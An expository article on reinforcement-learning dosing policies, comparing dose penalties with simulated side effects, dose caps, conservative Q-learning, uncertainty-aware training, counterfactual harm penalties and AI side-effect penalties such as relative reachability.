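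Another common test is to plot mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Mortality is usually lowest where the gap is zero, but this doesn't show that the policy is good, because Huang and colleagues found much the same pattern for a policy of giving no drug. Doctors give little of the drug to less ill patients, who mostly survive, so mortality is also low where the dose given is close to zero.

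Policies with similar average doses can also treat the sickest patients differently. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two policies on records from 47,144 intensive-care stays. One aimed only to reduce pain. The other also received a penalty if the patient died within 30 days of discharge, weighted ten times as heavily as pain. On average, both recommended doses close to those of doctors. For patients with many other illnesses, the pain-only policy tended to recommend more opioids and less propofol, while the other did the reverse.

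Patients whose care was closer to the pain-only policy were slightly more likely to die (a correlation of 0.12), and those whose care was closer to the other policy were less likely to die (−0.32). Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge that these correlations may only reflect who received which drugs. But the policies themselves differ in dose, and an average over all patients would have hidden that difference.

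### How to report the trade-off

Sweeps of the dose penalty's weight remain rare, although new sepsis studies still use the penalty. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) uses the reward

−(SOFA score) − λ × (vasopressor dose)

with a smoothed version of the score that itself includes vasopressor use. The drug therefore lowers the reward twice, and λ shows only part of its price. If SOFA is also the measure of success, a policy can appear to improve patients' health by withholding the drug.

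It is better to judge a policy by an outcome that isn't calculated from the dose, such as death. The *MedGym* benchmark (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) also trains policies on SOFA with a vasopressor penalty, but it reports safety separately using lactate, which often builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A policy can lower a patient's lactate by giving less drug only if the patient is better off without it.

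The return is a poor substitute for measures of patient outcomes because it already includes the penalty. In Yuan's experiment, the penalised policies had higher total rewards (−0.13 and −0.14) than four conventional trial designs (−0.16 to −0.18), although they chose the correct dose less often. Yuan warns against treating total reward as a measure of clinical performance and recommends reporting accuracy, toxic events, wrongful stops and unsafe doses together.

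With two or more measures, there may be no single best policy. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) defines one policy as dominating another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them means deciding how much of one outcome to give up for another. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) argues that a fixed weighted sum of survival and length of stay is too rigid for individual patients, and argues for learning a set of Pareto-optimal policies instead.

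Conventional treatments belong on the same plot. In Yuan's trials, a standard design called the continual reassessment method was correct 59.6% of the time, with 8.4 toxic events per trial. One of the two unpenalised settings was correct 59.5% of the time, with 9.8 toxic events. The standard design did better on both measures, so some of the unpenalised policy's extra toxicity did not improve accuracy. Comparing the penalised policy only with this unpenalised setting would make the penalty look better than it is.

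Kidane and colleagues (2026) report tumour shrinkage and total drug separately for learned chemotherapy policies in 100 virtual patients. A policy that could choose any dose shrank tumours by 84.1% with 27.1 units of drug, on average. A policy limited to seven dose levels shrank them less (82.8%) and used more drug (27.7 units), though its doses varied less from patient to patient.

Both policies used about 90% of the maximum possible total dose of 30 units, despite the dose penalty. For a typical patient, the drug made up more than a third of the seven-level policy's total cost, and full or nearly full doses were still worth giving most of the time. All the policies had the same penalty weight, so the study compares algorithms and does not measure how the penalty affected patient outcomes.

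Results also need splitting by severity, measured before treatment so that the policy can't influence it. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a policy that favours minimal intervention for milder cases, and moderate fluids with selective use of vasopressors for sicker ones. A uniform dose penalty doesn't vary with severity, and it weighs most heavily on patients who need long or intensive treatment.

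A short table can hold all of this. Suppose a simulator gave the following results for 1,000 patients, 900 with mild illness and 100 with severe illness, each averaged over several training runs:

| λ | Average total dose | Mortality, mild | Mortality, severe | Mortality, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 60 | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 35 | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 reduces the dose by 40 units per patient without additional deaths. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 saves another 25 units per patient and increases overall mortality by only one percentage point, but all ten additional deaths are among the 100 sickest patients. This second increase saves 25,000 units in total, or 2,500 for each additional death. A λ of 1 is therefore too high unless 2,500 units do at least as much harm as one death, which doctors can judge from what they know of the drug's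 toxicity.

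## What could account for side effects better than a dose penalty?

A dose penalty needs only one number and no knowledge of what the drug does to the body. The alternatives tie reductions in dose more closely to actual harm, but they need more information, such as a model of the side effect, a limit that doctors can defend, or records of past treatment.

### Simulating the side effect

When researchers can predict a side effect, they can build it into the simulator and penalise it directly in the reward. *Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology* (Maier, Hartung and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug for lung cancer. Paclitaxel slows the production of neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. Doctors grade the resulting shortage, neutropenia, from 0 (none) to 4 (life-threatening).

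Neutropenia is also a rough sign of benefit. Earlier studies linked some neutropenia during chemotherapy to longer survival, so a count that never falls may mean that the dose is too low. Maier and colleagues therefore gave these rewards after each three-week cycle:

−1 for grade 0

+1 for grades 1 to 3

−2 for grade 4

This reward has no dose term, yet it discourages both extremes. Suppose three doses had these effects in one type of patient:

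| Dose | Grade 0 | Grades 1–3 | Grade 4 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 55% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Medium | 10% | 75% | 15% | 0.35 |
| High | 2% | 58% | 40% | −0.24 |

The medium dose scores highest here, but the low dose might score highest for a patient with more sensitive bone marrow. A dose penalty would subtract the same amount for both patients for a given dose.

At the start of each of six cycles, the policy chooses one of 39 doses based on the patient's age, sex, neutrophil count before treatment and grades so far. Maier and colleagues trained it with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many complete courses of treatment and concentrates on the doses that have done best. Planning ahead matters because, in their model, paclitaxel gradually exhausts the marrow's stem cells, so a dose that is safe in the first cycle may be too high in the fourth.

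In 1,000 virtual patients, the policy led to substantially fewer cases of both grade 0 and grade 4 than standard dosing, which starts at 200 mg per square metre of body surface and drops by 20% after a grade 4. A published dosing table prevented the deepest falls in neutrophils but left more patients at grade 0. A uniform dose penalty would probably have both effects, because it also lowers doses for patients who tolerate the drug well.

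Maier and colleagues contrast their reward with Yauney and Shah's, which measured only tumour size and so needed a penalty to discourage very high doses. Maier and colleagues' reward still requires a judgement about weights. When they changed the score for grade 4 from −1 to −2 and then −3, grade 4 became rarer and grade 0 more common. But doctors can discuss how many cases of grade 0 they would accept to avoid one case of grade 4, which is easier than deciding how much to penalise each milligram.

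The method protects only against the side effects in the model. Paclitaxel can also damage nerves, which this simulator leaves out. If a patient's neutrophil count stayed high while nerve damage was getting worse, the reward would favour a higher dose. The comparison with standard dosing is probably too favourable to the method. The simulator predicted more grade 4 neutropenia under standard dosing than a real trial had found, partly because doctors in the trial also cut doses for other side effects.

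A target range can discourage some excessive dosing. De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for dosing givinostat, a drug for a disease in which the bone marrow makes too many blood cells. Its goal is to bring platelets, white cells and the proportion of red cells into their normal ranges together, so it is penalised for giving too much drug as well as too little. For low blood pressure, Wang and colleagues give the full reward anywhere between 65 and 80 mmHg. They explain that a reward that kept rising with pressure would favour the maximum dose. They also kept a squared dose penalty, since the drug could be doing harm elsewhere even when blood pressure is normal.

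### Capping the dose or the harm

Another option is to look for the best outcome within a limit:

maximise the expected outcome reward, subject to expected total harm ≤ d

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) gives this as the general form of a constrained problem, with a limit d that the designer chooses by hand. The harm can be anything the simulator measures, such as hours with dangerously low oxygen. If it is the total dose, the problem is closely related to a dose penalty. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and maximises

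outcome reward − λ × (total dose − d)

Since d is a constant, the best policy for any given λ is the same as under a dose penalty with that weight. With a penalty, the designer sets λ and finds out afterwards how much drug the policy uses. With a cap, the designer sets the amount of drug and training finds λ, typically by repeating an update such as

new λ = old λ + η × (total dose − d), but never below zero

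where η is a small step size. Suppose the cap is 60 units and η is 0.01. If the current policy averages 100 units, λ rises by 0.4, and if it averages 40, λ falls by 0.2. If the best treatment needs only 40 units, λ falls to zero and the cap has no effect.

The final λ also measures how much reward one more permitted unit of dose would add. If survival and death differ by 500 points, a final λ of 2 means that raising the cap by one unit per patient would save about four more patients in a thousand. If the designer multiplies the outcome reward by ten, the final λ will also be ten times as large, and the treatment will stay the same. A cap on total dose should use undiscounted doses, because discounting would understate the total for a long course.

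When patients are sicker, a policy with a fixed λ can give more drug wherever the benefit justifies the penalty. A fixed cap keeps the total dose the same, so λ rises and each patient has to benefit more to receive a unit. A cap is reasonable for a drug like doxorubicin, which is dangerous at a high lifetime total dose. It makes less sense for a drug whose harm is mild and proportional to dose, because stopping at the cap could do more harm than exceeding it.

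A cap on the average dose can also lead to a perverse policy. In the earlier sepsis example, mortality was 40% with no drug, 25% at 50 units and 5% at 100 units. If the average must not exceed 50 units, the best plan is to give half the patients 100 units and the other half nothing, which brings mortality to 22.5%. No doctor would accept choosing at random who gets the drug, so the cap has to apply to each patient. The simplest way is to track each patient's remaining allowance and rule out any dose that would exceed it. A ceiling on single doses works similarly. For interleukin-12, a ceiling of 300 nanograms per kilogram would rule out the dangerous dose of 1,000 without penalising the safe ones.

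Limits on harm itself can distinguish patients who tolerate a drug from those who don't. Bara and colleagues had to add such limits to their inflammation model. In their low-blood-pressure simulator, Wang and colleagues add up scores for excessive blood pressure, high lactate, low urine output and low oxygen, and cap the average at 0.8 with a learned multiplier. Vasopressors can cause the first three, so the cap discourages high doses when they appear.

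But how well the cap works depends on the model. Policies trained on a patient's own simulator kept average lactate at about 1.9 mmol/L, just below the safety threshold of 2.0. Under policies trained on a model of the whole population, the same patients' lactate averaged about 3.6. The test included only ten patients, and results varied widely among them. Wang and colleagues also warn that simulators built from hospital records cannot establish how patients would have responded to treatments they did not receive.

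*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes that problem in a study of 18,923 intensive-care stays for sepsis. The study required oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. A policy trained with these limits on a model of the records had fewer unsafe readings in the model, but it almost never agreed with doctors. By the paper's measure, its vasopressor doses changed more than ten times as much from step to step as the doctors' doses did. The policy met the limits by choosing treatments for which the model had little or no evidence.

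Yan and colleagues then added a "guardian" that limits how often the policy may go outside the combinations of patient state and treatment found in the records. Agreement with doctors rose to 55%, and the dose changes became as smooth as the doctors' own. Estimated mortality was 1.4%, compared with 6.3% under the doctors' treatment. These figures are estimates from past records rather than trial results, so they are weak evidence that the policy would save lives.

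Learning the multiplier can fail too, because the policy and λ keep changing in response to each other. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such methods can oscillate, diverge or produce policies that earn almost no reward. In dosing, λ might rise while the policy is still bad at using the drug, and the policy could then learn to withhold it. A researcher should therefore report the final λ, the dose and the outcome for each training run.

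### Staying close to what doctors do

Hospital records reflect some of what doctors know about side effects. If doctors avoid a drug in patients with few platelets because it makes them bleed, the records will show few such treatments. A policy that stays close to the records will then avoid them too, even if its reward doesn't account for bleeding.

Conservative Q-learning uses this idea to counter the overestimation of rare treatments that Huang and colleagues described. It works on Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of the return from each action in a given state, and adds this term to the training error:

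α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The sum covers all possible actions, and α sets the strength of the term. The logarithm depends mostly on the highest Q-values, so reducing the error lowers them. The second part raises the Q-values of actions that doctors took. The term therefore lowers the Q-values of actions that are rated highly but rare in the records, and raises those of actions that doctors chose often.

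Suppose that, among very sick patients, doctors gave no drug 2% of the time, a low dose 18% of the time and a high dose 80% of the time. The algorithm initially gives no drug the highest value. One update from the extra term alone, with a step size of 1 to make the effect visible, changes the values like this:

| Treatment | Share of records | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 2% | 1.00 | 0.57 |
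| Low dose | 18% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| High dose | 80% | 0.50 | 1.03 |

The high dose now ranks first. The method is conservative about departing from practice, and where practice is aggressive, so is the policy.

*A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in hospital data. Doctors often gave high vasopressor doses to patients with the most severe organ failure. The new policy did the same, while an earlier policy trained without the conservative term did not. For less ill patients, the new policy mostly gave no vasopressor, as the doctors had. A dose penalty would have pushed the policy towards lower doses for the sickest patients as well.

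Following the doctors can help here, because policies learned from records may already under-treat. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a bias against aggressive treatment, which the sickest patients receive most often. A dose penalty would worsen this bias.

Kaushik and colleagues compared doses but did not estimate whether patients would have lived longer. They found that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the policy's, but the same was true of Huang and colleagues' no-drug policy.

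Staying close to practice also preserves doctors' mistakes. If they habitually give too much of a drug, the conservative term keeps the learned policy close to that dose, and it penalises unusually low doses just as it does unusually high ones. Yan and colleagues also object that a series of ordinary doses can still lead a patient into a condition that is rare in the records, where the algorithm's estimates are unreliable. Adding their guardian to conservative Q-learning raised agreement with doctors from 79% to 91%. But neither method helps with a drug that no doctor has given, or with most combinations of 12 cytokine treatments.

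### Training for an uncertain simulator

Researchers seldom know a simulator's parameters exactly, so they can train a policy on many versions of it, each with different values for parameters such as how fast an infection spreads or how strongly a drug acts. Maximising the average return across versions favours treatments that work in most of them. Maximising the worst return is more cautious and gives up some benefit in the more likely versions.

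Using many versions of a simulator protects against errors in what it includes, but can't reveal a harm that every version leaves out. If a thousand versions of a sepsis simulator have no platelets, interferon-gamma causes no bleeding in any of them, whatever the infection rate or the strength of the immune response. Their agreement would not be evidence that the drug is safe, because none of them could have shown bleeding.

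A researcher could add a guessed harm to each version. Suppose that each unit of drug does k points of harm, and that k is equally likely to be 0, 0.05 or 0.4. If the policy sees no sign of which value applies, its average return is

outcome reward − 0.15 × total dose

because 0.15 is the mean of the three values. This is an ordinary dose penalty, with λ equal to the expected harm per unit. Training for the worst case would give λ = 0.4. If the patient shows early signs of harm, such as a falling platelet count, and the simulator includes them, the policy can do better. It can stop the drug in patients with k = 0.4 and continue it in those with k = 0, whereas a fixed penalty has to treat them alike.

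Other methods estimate how uncertain a policy is about each patient. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, developed one for sepsis, in which the policy chooses every hour among nine combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The algorithm estimates the whole range of possible returns for each treatment, because two treatments with the same average can carry different risks of death. They also trained several networks on different samples of the patients, and the recommendations are less reliable where the networks' estimates differ. The proposed decision-support system combines the estimated returns, the uncertainty and an estimate of what a doctor would do.

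For patients who later died, the range of returns often had two peaks, one for survival and one for death, as early as 48 hours beforehand. The networks disagreed more as patients deteriorated, partly because such conditions were uncommon in the data. Near death, they consistently recommended vasopressors, while doctors gave them only about 40% of the time and less in the last ten hours. Requiring a set share of the networks to agree before giving the drug led to similar recommendations. Caution about uncertainty therefore didn't mean giving less drug. (Some families had probably decided to stop treatment, which the data did not record, so the gap doesn't show that the doctors were wrong.)

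Maier and colleagues found that ignoring uncertainty can be harmful. When a common method dosed each patient according to the single most likely estimate of their parameters, grade 4 neutropenia rose from 10.5% of patients in the first cycle to 23.5% in the sixth, even though the method used their blood tests. A method that used the full range of plausible parameters kept more patients in the target range. But all these methods measure uncertainty about things in the model or the records, so networks trained on the same records can make the same predictions about a treatment whose main side effect nobody recorded.

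### Comparing with another treatment

A treatment that is best on average can still leave some patients worse off than a milder one would have. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with four imaginary patients who can receive either surgery or medication at each of two points in time. Operating both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only the first time gives 29 and lowers the average harm rate from a half to a quarter.

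Their reward subtracts a penalty for this kind of harm:

outcome − β × (probability that the patient does worse than under a reference treatment)

Unlike a dose penalty, a penalty on expected harm subtracts little for a strong treatment that helps nearly everyone. Li and colleagues show that a given value of the penalty's weight, β, corresponds to some cap on total expected harm, just as λ corresponds to a cap on dose.

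They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with monthly measurements over five years. One of their sets of results was:

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment frequencies in the data | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Learned with β = 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| Learned with β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

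At β = 3, the penalty more than halved the harm rate and lowered the outcome by 12%. Raising β from 5 to 7 reduced harm further with almost no further drop in the outcome. The comparison includes a policy trained without the penalty, so it shows the trade-off that most studies of dose penalties leave out.

The harm rate depends on the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments, which nobody can observe because each patient receives only one treatment at a time. Suppose the stronger treatment has an average outcome of 1.0 and the reference 0.8, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a patient's two possible outcomes are independent, the stronger treatment harms 44% of patients. With the same averages but a correlation of 0.9, it harms 33%, and with a perfect positive correlation it harms nobody. Li and colleagues recommend trying several correlations,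 and their penalised policies had low harm rates at each of the three they tried.

The method also counts only harm that appears in the outcome score. If the score measures control of the virus and recovery of the immune system, liver damage counts only when it affects one of these. The method can protect a minority of patients from a treatment that suits the majority, but only when the harm affects their scores.

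### Penalising the change a treatment causes

AI agents in general have a related problem. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because breaking the vase doesn't lower its reward. Listing everything the robot should leave intact is impractical, so some researchers penalise the changes it causes.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The penalty is the average, over all possible states x, of

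max(0, reachability of x from the baseline − reachability of x from the current state)

Reachability is highest for states that the agent can reach quickly and zero for those it can't reach. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it incurs a penalty. Moving a chair incurs little or no penalty, because the agent can move it back.

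Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaces states with a set of extra goals. For each goal i, the algorithm estimates how well the agent could pursue it after action a and after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences:

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

In small grid worlds, even randomly generated goals often led the agent to avoid side effects. An agent that keeps many options open tends to preserve things its designers forgot to mention.

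In medicine, these penalties would track harm more closely than a dose penalty does. They would penalise a small dose that permanently destroyed a patient's hearing far more than a large dose that had no lasting effects. Doctors could choose goals such as breathing without a machine, keeping the kidneys working and remaining fit for later chemotherapy.

But doing nothing is a poor baseline for a patient who will die without treatment. Suppose a drug raises the chance of kidney recovery from 0.3 to 0.8. Attainable utility preservation would add a penalty of 0.5 for that improvement, because it counts gains as well as losses. Relative reachability would add no penalty, because it counts only losses. Using standard care as the baseline, or counting only losses of function, would suit medicine better. The comparison also has to extend far enough into the future, because a 90-day simulation would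 not include heart damage that appears after five years.

These methods need a simulator that includes whatever the drug might damage. If the simulator does not model the heart, a drug's damage to the heart will not affect which states are reachable or which goals are attainable. The methods are more promising when the simulator tracks something that the reward leaves out. The IIRABM, for example, counts several types of immune cell, but the sepsis rewards covered only damage, recovery and death. A policy might reduce damage by wiping out cells that the patient will need to fight the next infection. A penalty on lost options could discourage this without anyone having to choose a weight for each type of cell.

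### When a dose penalty is still reasonable

A dose penalty suits concerns that actually depend on the amount of treatment, such as spending on a drug, use of a hospital's limited supply or drain on a stimulator's battery. A very small penalty can also break ties between treatments with nearly equal outcomes.

A dose penalty is most defensible as a stand-in for side effects when harm rises roughly in proportion to dose over the range the policy can use, the policy has no measurements that would reveal the harm early, and evidence outside the simulator can provide an estimate of the average harm per unit. The best λ is then the expected harm per unit, as in the example with three values of k. If the drugs differ in toxicity, each needs its own λ.

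New cytokine combinations leave a designer with few alternatives to a dose penalty. Doctors' records don't cover these combinations, the simulator lacks the organs they might injure, and nobody knows a safe cap for the combined dose. Early trials of the individual drugs can supply ceilings for single doses and rough values of λ. The designer can then penalise doses below those ceilings and lower λ as researchers add side effects to the simulator.
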